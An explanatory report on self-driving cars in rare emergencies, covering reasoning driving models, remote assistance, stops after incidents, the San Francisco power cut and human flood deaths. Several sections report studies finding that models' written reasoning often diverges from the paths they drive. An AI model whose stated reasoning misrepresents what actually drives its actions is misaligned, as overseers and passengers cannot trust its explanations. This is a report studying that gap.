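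In closed-loop simulation, *Alpamayo-R1* reports 35% fewer departures from the road and 25% fewer close encounters for the reasoning model than for the version that output only paths. The simulator replayed 75 difficult 20-second scenes, with the other road users following their recorded movements. With so few scenes, a difference in only a few runs could account for the 25% reduction. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car moved more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there. That is reasonable for ordinary driving, but it makes the test a poor measure of performance in emergencies where a car should do something very different from the recording, such as turn around.

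According to NVIDIA, reinforcement learning raised reasoning quality by 45% and agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the training directly rewarded both qualities, and a model critic scored the reasoning. Neither figure shows that the reasoning caused the action. The same picture of a lorry could lead a model both to write "slow down for the lorry" and to plan to slow down, even if the plan didn't depend on the written reasoning.

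NVIDIA also tested the model in a real car on city streets and reports that it took 99 milliseconds to produce a path. A car at 65 mph travels about 3 metres in that time. This shows that a model of this type can run fast enough for traffic, but a successful city drive is not evidence of how it would handle rare emergencies.

### An independent test on German roads

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested two later versions, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, and eight other reasoning models in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They also present KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 nine-second scenes from Karlsruhe and the surrounding region. The scenes show construction zones, accidents, road closures, heavy rain, snow, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h. Each scene has an instruction such as "use right lane". In some scenes, the researchers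 deliberately chose an instruction the car could not carry out, for example because something blocked the way.

The researchers score a path by comparing it with several reference paths, since there is often more than one good way to drive. The expert's own path is worth 10, the same manoeuvre at the wrong speed 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction 4. Leaving the road is worth 1 and crashing 0. For acceptable driving, the basic formula is

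score = similarity to the closest reference × value of that reference

A path that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed reference therefore gets 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. Jerky or winding paths lose points, and a smooth path that matches no reference gets 3.5. These scores correlated at 0.59 with results from a full driving simulator, so they are a useful but rough guide.

The table compares networks that write no reasoning with four driving models that do. It also includes two experiments on the reasoning models. In one, the researchers removed the reasoning. In the other, they discarded the model's path and had a simple program carry out the steering and speed changes that the text described.

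| Model | Score | Scenes where the path follows all the stated actions | Score without reasoning | Score when a program carries out the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona (no written reasoning) | 2.74 | – | – | – |
| UniAD (no written reasoning) | 3.29 | – | – | – |
| DMAD (no written reasoning) | 3.52 | – | – | – |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 3.85 | 4.42 |
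| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to unusual scenes. That is true of three of the four, but AutoVLA scored below both UniAD and DMAD. Even Alpamayo 2 had a median score of 3.5, which suggests that in a typical scene its path was not close to any of the good references.

Some general-purpose models did surprisingly well. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05, both higher than all three networks that produce no written reasoning. Neither model was trained specifically for driving, and each received only one front image, the car's past movement and the instruction. This is some of the best evidence that general knowledge can carry over to driving, though part of the score comes from sensibly continuing the car's past movement.

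The test of whether a model follows its stated actions is strict. It checks for a speed change and a steering action in the first three seconds and again in the last two, and all four must match. Slowing "slightly" instead of "strongly" counts as a failure. Alpamayo 2 followed 56% of its individual actions, compared with 14% when all four had to match. The test's format may also explain part of the gap between stated and actual actions, because the explanations used to train Alpamayo-R1 name at most one speed decision and one steering decision, while the test checks two of each.

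Even when the researchers also accepted the second most likely reading of each action in the text, Alpamayo 2 still followed only 67% of the actions in its text. The mismatch also persisted when general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

### Why better driving and ignored reasoning can coexist

Alpamayo 2 scored 5.10 without its reasoning, slightly higher than with it and far higher than DMAD. Its advantage over the older networks therefore can't depend on the text it writes while driving. The advantage more likely comes from its training, which used far more data and a stronger vision-language model.

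Learning to write explanations may still have helped. To explain a stop, a model has to pick out the stop sign and the waiting cars, and the action expert can use that same information directly from the image. NVIDIA's comparison supports this, because of two versions with the same basic design, the one that learned to explain planned slightly better paths. If so, learning to explain improves the model's driving, but the explanations it writes after training have little effect on how it drives.

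In another test of this commentary, Wagner and colleagues raised a setting that controls the randomness of the text until the Alpamayo models wrote nonsense, such as a string of unrelated words in several scripts. The paths got only moderately worse, probably because information from the cameras reaches the path without going through the text. OneVL separates the text from the path by design, since a different part of the network writes the text after the model has done the internal processing that determines the path.

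For eight of the ten models tested, the text contained a better plan than the path did, since carrying out the stated actions with a simple program improved their scores. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which did better by departing from some of their stated actions. Words are also a coarse way to describe driving, and the program scored only 5.93 out of 10 when it carried out a description of what the expert driver had done.

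Reasoning could still matter in a few very strange scenes without noticeably changing these average scores. If it raised the score by 3 points in 2% of scenes, the average would rise by only 0.06, which is less than the normal variation between runs of Alpamayo 2. The experiments show that reasoning seldom matters in construction zones and heavy rain, but they can't rule out that it would matter when an aircraft is landing.

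A weak link between a model's text and its planned path is most worrying in rare emergencies. In a construction zone, the model can plan a path based on thousands of recorded examples, even if the text has no influence. There are almost no examples of a landing aircraft, so the model's general knowledge is the main thing that could help. If that knowledge appears in the text but does not affect the path, the model may describe the danger correctly and still steer the car into it.

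A more precise test would replace the model's reasoning instead of removing or scrambling it. Researchers could show a model an open road, insert a sentence saying a plane is about to land there, and check whether the model changes its path. They could also insert "the road is clear" when the picture shows a flood. A model that follows inserted text too readily would also be dangerous, because one mistaken sentence could override good evidence from the cameras.

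### Using words to steer

One way to strengthen the link between reasoning and driving is to split the model in two and connect the parts with written instructions. In *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a high-level model receives the front camera image, the car's recent speed and heading, and a navigation command. It describes the other road users, then writes an instruction, such as to slow quickly and move slightly right. A low-level model plans the path from the image and this instruction, without receiving the description or the navigation command. If the high-level model decides to wait, that decision can reach the low-level model only through the instruction.

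Gao and colleagues tested the system in the driving simulator CARLA on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes. They compared it with SimLingo, a single model that also writes an intended action before it plans. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. SimLingo scored 85.94. Splitting the work between two models raised the score to 88.81, and training with more detailed instructions and descriptions raised it further to 90.71.

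The researchers also selected 80 routes in 11 difficult categories and named them Bench2Drive-LongTail. SteerVLA scored 91.91 there and SimLingo 83.87. Nearly all of the difference came from three categories:

| Category | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.66 | 96.50 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.91 | 86.33 |
| Blocked junction | 5 | 76.86 | 100.00 |

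In each of these, the car has to work out why its way is blocked and how to get past, so it makes sense that reasoning would help most. There was little to gain in categories that mainly require quick braking. SteerVLA did slightly worse than SimLingo with jaywalking pedestrians, at 95 against 100. Both did poorly with emergency vehicles, at 76 and 70.

This is better evidence than a high reasoning score, because the instructions feed directly into planning and the car's behaviour improves. But the training drives came from the same simulator, and some categories have only five routes. The system can also follow a bad instruction. Gao and colleagues report that it may fail to recover after an early or aggressive lane change, which is a well-known weakness of imitation learning.

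### Invented objects and evidence in the picture

Language models sometimes describe things that aren't there, which could make a car brake hard on a freeway. As with lidar scans, even a tiny error rate per image would produce regular false alarms over hours of driving. Aircraft so rarely land in front of cars that nearly every report of one would be false unless the car checked it in some other way.

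One check is to make the model locate what it describes in the image. *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added labels for this purpose to WOD-E2E, a collection of unusual driving scenes that Waymo released for research. People marked up to five things in each image that should influence the driver and ranked them by importance. The labels also record what each thing is doing, what it may do next and what it means for the car. A model trained on these labels has to give the position of each thing before it explains its decision.

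After this training, Alpamayo 1.5 found 79% of the important objects and pointed exactly to 92% of those, or about 73% of all the important objects. Alpamayo-R1 found 62% but pointed exactly to only 40% of those, or about 25% overall. So a model may name the right object without being able to show where it is, and readers can't tell from the text alone whether it can.

The models were much better at identifying objects than at judging what those objects would do, or in Endsley's terms, better at perception than at projection. Alpamayo 1.5 named the type correctly for 98% of the objects it had found, but its recall was 71% for what they were doing and 58% for what they were about to do. Each answer was based on a single moment, which makes movement hard to judge. Projection is the skill a driver most needs when an aircraft is coming down.

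Bao and colleagues tested the models' paths on 456 images from WOD-E2E. People had rated three possible paths for each image, and a model scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. All models in the following table were trained on WOD-E2E's driving data.

| Model | No added reasoning labels | Reasoning without pointing | Reasoning with pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 6.66 | 7.10 | 7.81 |
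| Qwen3-VL | 5.37 | 7.44 | 7.54 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (small version) | 5.21 | 7.35 | 7.56 |

Pointing helped all three models, but only Alpamayo 1.5 improved much. Its score of 7.81 was the highest of the eight models in the study. The scores understate how much the models differed in path accuracy. Without the added labels, the small Cosmos-Reason2 still scored 5.21, although its planned paths were off by nearly 28 metres on average over five seconds, compared with 2.94 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 at its best.

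These results show that training with grounded explanations improves paths, but they don't show that the explanations determine the paths. Bao and colleagues trained the models on some examples with only a path so that they could still go directly from image to action, and the models could be doing that here too. Reasoning models had already done well on Waymo's data before this study; *Alpamayo-R1* notes that one called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 driving challenge.

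Pointing also makes it possible to check the model's output against other sensors. If a model points at an aircraft on the road, lidar should detect something solid there. If it points at floodwater, a gap in the lidar data at that spot would support the claim. Lidar may not help with smoke or a distant aircraft.

### What the tests leave out

None of these studies describes a test with a flooded road, a fire or an aircraft. Wagner and colleagues include heavy rain, snow, accidents and a protest by climate activists. Gao and colleagues' 11 categories include loss of control on a slippery surface and emergency vehicles, but not water deep enough to float a car. For WOD-E2E, Wagner and colleagues mention construction zones, debris and special vehicles. WOD-E2E's thousands of recordings may contain a flooded street or a burning car that the studies don't mention, but an overall score would not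 show how a model handled it.

NVIDIA's experiments with Alpamayo-R1 used only forward cameras, as did Gao and colleagues and Bao and colleagues, so none of these systems could have seen an aircraft landing from behind. Gao and colleagues found that their system could not see an emergency vehicle approaching from the rear, which is a milder form of the same problem. Wagner and colleagues, however, gave the driving models a view all around the car.

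Researchers could fill some of these gaps with generated scenes or with recordings such as those of the Brisbane floods. The most useful test would measure whether the car stopped in time, and whether it still stopped when the researchers removed its reasoning. If a model passed only with its reasoning, that would be strong evidence that reasoning in language can handle an emergency that recorded driving doesn't cover.

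### Fast reactions and slow reasoning

Written reasoning takes time because a model produces it one token at a time. The delays in these studies differ enormously.

| System | Time per decision | Distance covered at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.099 seconds | 3 metres |
| SteerVLA | 2.51 seconds | 73 metres |
| Models in the study by Bao and colleagues | 4.5 to 7 seconds | 130 to 203 metres |

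NVIDIA designed its model to run in a car, while the others are research systems running on different hardware. In the simulator, SteerVLA made 20 decisions per simulated second, which was possible only because the simulation paused while the model computed each one. Gao and colleagues did not try to make it faster, though they expect standard techniques to help. But a car that had to wait several seconds for each decision could not drive on a freeway.

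The usual reply is that a car doesn't have to reason about everything. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions AdaThinkDrive, a model that has learned to write out its reasoning only when a scene needs it. The anomaly detector described earlier applies the same principle by passing only unusual scenes to a large language model. Another approach is to run a fast system continuously with a slow one beside it. SteerVLA has two levels but doesn't work this way, because its low-level model waits for a new instruction at every step.

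In December 2025, Waymo described a pairing of this kind in its own cars. According to the company, one part of its model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets rare and complicated scenes. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle might be physically clear, but the vision-language model could signal that the car should turn around or take another route. This is the company's description of its design, not a test result. Waymo's recall filings don't show how the vision-language model interpreted the floodwater in San Antonio or the closed lanes near Burlingame, or whether the planner overrode it.

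The fast system can give the slow one more time by slowing the car as soon as something looks odd. Suppose the reasoning takes 5 seconds and the car is travelling at 65 mph when an aircraft's shadow crosses the road. If the car holds its speed until the reasoning finishes, it covers 145 metres and needs another 84 to stop, a total of 229. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared while it waits, it covers 120 metres and needs another 36, a total of 156. The answer still arrives only 3 seconds before the aircraft touches down, so a delay of 7 seconds would leave almost no time to use it.

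A flood gives the car more time because the water isn't rushing towards it. At 40 mph, a car that detects a suspicious surface 100 metres ahead and slows gently for the same 5 seconds covers about 64 metres and can then stop in another 6 metres. If it is safe to wait there, the car can stop before the water and run the slow model again on a closer view.

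## Stopping, staying off the road and asking a human

A car that can stop safely and wait may not need a slow model at all, because a person can look at the scene instead. The view that a car only has to avoid obstacles, stop and ask for help relies heavily on the car being able to wait safely and a person being able to assess the scene. The company can also keep the car in the depot when forecasters expect bad weather.

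This approach is appealing because the same few responses cover emergencies nobody has thought of. In Koopman's hypothetical of 100,000 rare types of surprise, a company that trains its software on one type at a time never catches up, but braking works equally well for a sofa, a sinkhole and a landed aircraft. Braking also helps before the car has stopped, since halving its speed removes three-quarters of its kinetic energy. Most doubts are about what happens after the car stops, while the emergency continues around it.

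### Where a car comes to rest

Some stops that count as a minimal risk condition are much more dangerous than others. A car may park at the kerb, stop on a freeway shoulder or, if it can reach neither, stop in its lane. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the car can achieve at the time, which may still be high.

Companies also rely on this condition when human help fails. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if a truck asks for help and nobody replies, it would do something safe, such as pull off the freeway (Interiano, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). Markey's office objects in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that such plans assume a vehicle can get off the road without a person's guidance.

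On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo without freeway-driving capability onto US Route 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The company was then testing freeway driving with only some of its cars. According to Understanding AI, the car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder to pull onto. Four vehicles came off the ramp and got round it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth pulled out and hit a pickup truck, which then fell from the road. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

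The danger of such a stop grows with every vehicle that has to get past. If each has a chance p of crashing, the chance of at least one crash among n vehicles is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each passing vehicle has an illustrative 1% chance of crashing, the chance of a crash is about 5% after five vehicles. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami described a Waymo that reached the edge of its permitted area during roadworks, braked hard and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes until a tow truck came. Nobody crashed, though several cars had to swerve. At the rate of traffic on US 101, about 98 vehicles would have passed in that time, and the same 1% risk per vehicle would have given a 63% chance of a crash.

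Both cars stopped because they had reached a limit on where they were allowed to drive. A person who took a wrong turn onto a freeway would continue to the next exit, since stopping there is more dangerous than being on the wrong road. Engineers could program that preference as a simple rule, so these two cases are weak evidence that cars need general reasoning. They do show that a car restricted in where it may drive can do something dangerous when it reaches a limit unexpectedly.

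In a letter published with Interiano's, Waymo says that specially trained staff can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder at 2 mph. At that speed, the car takes about 22 seconds to travel 20 metres. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training, and it would not have helped on a stretch of road with no shoulder.

### Moving off after a collision

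Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but in 2023 it badly injured a woman in San Francisco. A human driver struck her and threw her in front of a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Staying put can also be wrong. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency services lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers had probably studied the Cruise case and may have made their cars less likely to move after a crash.

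No fixed rule works in both cases, since "pull over" fails in the first and "stay put" fails in the second. The car has to locate the person. It might do this with a camera or pressure sensor under the car, or with software that keeps track of a pedestrian who has disappeared from view, as the logic programs described earlier do with a cyclist behind a lorry. Even then, the car would have to determine which direction of movement would free a foot and which would injure it further.

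In another case, a person made that judgement for the car. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the child walked to the kerb. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the side of the street. The car had stopped almost immediately and had time to wait for the agent.

### Stopping under an aircraft or beside rising water

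A car should clearly brake if an aircraft lands ahead of it and slides to a halt, but if the aircraft comes down from behind, braking can cause the two to collide.

Suppose an aircraft touches down 20 metres behind a car at 33 metres per second and slows at 4 metres per second squared. If the car holds its speed of 30 metres per second, the aircraft gains only about a metre before it starts to drop back. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the aircraft hits it after 4 seconds, at a closing speed of 7 metres per second. If the car had already stopped in the landing path, the aircraft could have hit it at 33 metres per second.

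Deciding to drive on doesn't require the software to recognise an aircraft. A planner that tracks a fast object behind the car and compares the car's possible paths would calculate that braking makes a collision more likely. But a policy of stopping when unsure would make the car brake, which is the wrong response here. Traffic ahead may also brake and prevent the car from driving on.

Stopping near floodwater becomes dangerous later, as the water rises. Suppose a car stops 5 metres short of a flooded dip on a 3% slope, and the water rises by a centimetre a minute. The water's edge moves about 33 centimetres up the road each minute, so it reaches the car after 15 minutes. After another 38 minutes, the water is deep enough to float the sedan from the earlier calculation. If the car had stopped in water already 20 cm deep, it would float after 18 minutes. Stopping short of the water gives someone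 time to act, but the car still has to move to higher ground, and someone or something has to notice that the water is rising.

### Weather triggers, map exclusions and pauses

A company can avoid that problem by keeping its cars away from the water. The simplest method is to stop the whole service when an official warning arrives. Waymo did this in December 2025, when the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for the San Francisco Bay Area, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

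Map exclusions are more selective. The route planner treats the road network as a set of linked segments, each with a cost in time or distance, and looks for the cheapest way through. To exclude a segment, the company removes it or gives it an infinite cost. The exclusion can depend on the weather:

close the segment if recent rain + forecast rain > limit for that segment

A dip with poor drainage would get a lower limit than a hilltop. This rule is simplified, because Waymo's recall report to NHTSA after the San Antonio flood doesn't give the actual one. Waymo can exclude a whole type of road in the same way, as it did with freeways after the construction-zone incidents.

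Someone has to choose these limits and can easily get them wrong, as happened in Atlanta. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in May 2026 only after its cars had driven onto flooded roads in the previous week's storms, so the pause could prevent only later incidents.

The Bay Area pause of 23 November began before the weather it was meant to avoid. Waymo announced it on the Sunday and stopped service at 4 a.m. on the Monday, citing "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", according to WSB Radio (2026). An atmospheric river is a long band of very moist air that can bring days of rain, and king tides are the highest tides of the year. The tides were due to peak on the Tuesday and Wednesday. San Francisco's mayor said the city had been talking to Waymo about the forecasts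 for several days, the Los Angeles Times reports. Cars had stalled in the rain the week before, so it's hard to tell how far Waymo was acting on the forecast and how far it was reacting to the embarrassment of those stalls.

The pause meant no robotaxis at the start of Thanksgiving week, although the mayor was also asking residents to avoid unnecessary travel. A company can accept that disruption a few times a year, but it couldn't run a service if it paused for every emergency that might happen without warning.

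| Emergency | Usual warning | What a company can do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding from king tides | Tide tables give the dates long ahead | Close low roads on those days |
| A large winter storm | Days | Pause service across the region |
| A flash flood | Hours or less | Close known dips and bring cars in |
| Planned roadworks | Days, if the schedule reaches the company | Route around them |
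| A power cut | Usually none, but many dark signals soon reveal it | Prepare a response for the whole fleet |
| A building fire | None | Close nearby streets once responders report it |
| An aircraft losing power | Seconds | Nothing, short of avoiding large roads altogether |

Keeping cars out of the affected area works best for the emergencies at the top of the table. For fires and power cuts, this can begin only after some cars are already there.

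### What a remote assistant sees and does

For those cars, the remaining option is to ask a person. Most systems use remote assistance, in which staff give information or suggest a path while the car's software keeps control of steering and braking. The letters published with Interiano's describe several versions. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned movements. Motional's staff have access to the outside cameras and sensors but not to the cabin, and they can approve the car's plan or propose another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, but only after starting from a standstill.

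Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. This is enough only because most cars need no help at any given moment and agents don't watch particular cars. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to a shared pool. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent replies.

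Waymo says its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. Little of that is network delay, which has a median of 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of the agents work. At 65 mph, a car travels about 15 metres during a network round trip to the Philippines, but 145 metres in the 5 seconds that a person might take to look at the scene and reply. The difference in delay between centres, which the senator's office emphasises, matters less than the time agents spend thinking, at least while the car does its own driving.

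Waymo says remote assistance isn't designed for avoiding collisions as they happen. A remote agent would be no use in the eight seconds between an aircraft's shadow appearing and the aircraft landing, but could be very useful a minute later, when the car has to decide whether to wait, turn round or clear a lane for ambulances. Zoox's staff did something similar when they guided a robotaxi backwards out of the smoke in Las Vegas.

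A remote agent can't see everything a driver on the spot could. A person looking at a camera image can't tell how deep muddy water is any better than software can. But the agent has general knowledge and can phone someone. The agent's job changes as the software improves. In 2022, unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of Motional's remote interactions. By March 2026 their share was about 6%, because the cars had got better at going around things. Motional didn't publish the total number of interactions, and the senator's office found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help.

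### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. No one was hurt. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these as preliminary findings, and investigators have not yet determined the cause.

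The car had responded correctly until it received help. The senator's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to be the main explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the licensing concern is about Waymo's overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter either, because the bus was still showing its signals as the car pulled away. Simple human error is more plausible, though the agent may also have had a poor view of the bus.

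Waymo and the other companies say that their cars can reject bad advice. The senator's office thinks this case casts doubt on that claim, and it does, though more for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. An answer to a question is harder to check, since the car asked because it was unsure how to read the scene.

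The software could still treat an agent's answer as possibly wrong. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents are wrong 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" changes the odds that the signals are active from 9 to 1 to 1 to 11, which leaves about an 8% chance. That is well above the illustrative 2% threshold in the earlier stopping rule, so the car should stay where it is and ask a second agent. If the car had initially been only 50% sure, the same answer would lower the chance to 1%, and it could reasonably go.

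### The San Francisco power cut

Asking a human for help is harder when many cars ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in these requests caused a backlog. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

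More than a month later, Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission the details. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not proceed without outside help, though Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Requests began to run well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55.

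KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than vehicles. It also reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times.

The city reports more serious incidents. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another Waymo that blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, an average of 5 minutes each. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to put emergency services through to a person within 30 seconds.

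Two details suggest that the queue of requests was only part of the problem. At 2:20 p.m., well before the surge, the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it. Reports to the city also peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A suspension stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to get off it.

### How quickly a queue grows

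Remote assistance can run with few staff because cars in different places usually need help for unrelated reasons. If a company receives an average of 130 independent requests a minute, the number typically varies by about 11 (the square root of 130), and short peaks soon even out. In a disaster, the requests are correlated because hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason.

Waymo has published neither its request rate nor how long an answer takes to prepare, so the following numbers are illustrative apart from the 70 agents. If each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, the team can answer 140 a minute. Suppose normal demand is 130 and the power cut adds 20. Then

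backlog = (150 − 140) × minutes since the surge began

wait for a new request ≈ backlog / 140

After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes just over two minutes to reach an agent, long enough to count as one of the 1,593 stops. By the suspension, 55 minutes after the surge began, the wait is nearly four minutes. If the power cut had added only 5 requests a minute, the agents would have kept up.

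Waiting cars can also create more requests by blocking others. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, pictures from that Saturday show some robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and clearing them may be hard if the company treats each car as independent. If every ten requests led to three more from cars stuck behind, the extra 20 a minute would become about 29, and the backlog would grow almost twice as fast.

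On the published figures, requests would have averaged only about 11 a minute between noon and 11 p.m. if each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one. That should not overwhelm 70 agents, who can answer 140 a minute at 30 seconds each, even if the peak was several times higher. So either most of the agents were already busy, answers took much longer than 30 seconds, cars sent repeated requests, only a few agents had the right training, or fewer were on duty in December than in February. A shortage of trained agents is possible because Waymo certifies its agents for particular kinds of request.

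On these assumptions, five extra agents would have handled the surge. A bigger disaster would be much harder to staff for, and San Francisco's agencies are planning for an earthquake that could block roads and start fires across the city. If all 3,000 cars requested help at once, the last would wait about 21 minutes. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings said the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

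Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask fewer questions. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as without power so that cars there cross more decisively and ask less often. This is better than hiring alone because it stops the queue from forming, but it is tailored to power cuts. At a hearing in March 2026, city departments wanted Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" messages straight into its software, and the company's representative couldn't commit to doing so. On the night of the power cut, the city had sent two such messages about the burning building before a dispatcher called to report the Waymo blocking the crew's way.

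### Who does the reasoning instead

A driver in a blackout sees dark shop windows as well as dark traffic signals, and realises that the next junction will probably be the same. Waymo's cars now get that information from a mark on a map. Somebody still has to understand what is happening, but that person has more information than any single driver and can make one judgement for hundreds of cars. If the judgement is wrong, it affects all of them.

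Planning ahead also moves the reasoning from the car to people. Whoever closes a low stretch of road in heavy rain has already worked out where the water will collect and what it would do to a car. This can work for emergencies that develop over minutes or hours, provided the company has anticipated the emergency and has enough staff to respond when every car needs help at once. In San Francisco, the city's emergency crews have been doing some of this work, though the city never agreed to it. According to the county's transport authority (SFCTA), city officials and Waymo agree that companies rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

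The car must still detect when it needs help, because Waymo's agents respond to requests and don't watch for trouble. A car that confidently misreads a scene may therefore get no help. The car in San Antonio detected the water and kept going, and there is no public evidence that the one in Los Angeles requested help before it drove past an armed arrest. Detecting that something is wrong takes less understanding than working out what it is, so a good detector of unusual scenes might be enough. It would have to be sensitive enough to flag the arrest without sending more requests than the agents can handle.

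A self-driving car has to handle the first few seconds of an emergency without human help. In a flood or a blackout, it can usually slow down and then wait for a person. With a crashing aircraft overhead, those seconds may be all the time there is, and the car has to decide whether to brake or keep driving using whatever understanding it already has.

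## How human drivers fare in the same emergencies

People who argue that self-driving systems need situational reasoning usually point to human drivers, who can work out what brown water or a low aircraft means without having trained on either. But drivers who understand a hazard can still respond badly to it. Dozens of Americans die in flooded vehicles every year, and most of them probably knew that floodwater was dangerous.

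### Deaths in flooded vehicles

Floods killed 230 people in the United States in 2025, 66 of them (29%) in vehicles, according to the National Weather Service's *2025 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2026). In 2024 the count was 34 of 145 (23%), according to its *2024 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2025). Both shares are lower than the usual figure, given in PBS's *Why flash floods are the nation's top storm-related cause of death*, that nearly half of flood deaths involve vehicles.

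These percentages depend heavily on how many people die outside vehicles. Texas had 144 of the 2025 deaths, including 42 at camps and 36 in permanent homes, but only 20 in vehicles. In the rest of the country, 46 of the 86 deaths (53%) were in vehicles.

The number of flood deaths in vehicles has been steadier than their share of all flood deaths. Butler Eagle's *Driving a leading cause in flooding fatalities* gives the weather service's counts for 2021 to 2023. With the two later years, the total is 260 deaths in five years, or 52 a year. The National Weather Service's *NWS Flood Fatality Data* lists 209 for 2008 to 2011, also about 52 a year. The share fell from 59% in the earlier period to 37% in the later one because more people died outside vehicles.

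### Why drivers enter the water

The hydrologist Hatim Sharif studied flood deaths going back to 1959 and found that 86% of the victims had driven or walked into the water, according to Carrier Management (2025). He says this is partly because Texans think trucks are tough enough to get through a flood, and partly because people underestimate how deep and fast the water is, especially at night. Poor visibility and rush-hour habits also contribute.

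Some drivers, like cameras, can't judge the depth of dark water, and knowing how floods behave helps them only a little. Others recognise the danger but trust their truck to get through it, and they need no reasoning beyond the weather service's slogan, "Turn around, don't drown".

Experience can make this worse. Suppose a low crossing is deadly one time in 1,000 when it is wet. A driver who has crossed it wet 50 times has a 95% chance of never having had trouble (0.999 to the power of 50), and will naturally conclude that it is safe. Seeing other cars get through reinforces that belief. Someone who is almost home may also overestimate how bad it would be to turn back, which means setting c too high in the earlier stopping rule.

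Software with a good depth estimate and a simple rule against entering deep water would avoid several of the mistakes that kill people. These deaths can't be used to work out how often human drivers fail, because nobody counts the drivers who see the water and turn round, and they may well be the majority.

### Aircraft landing in traffic

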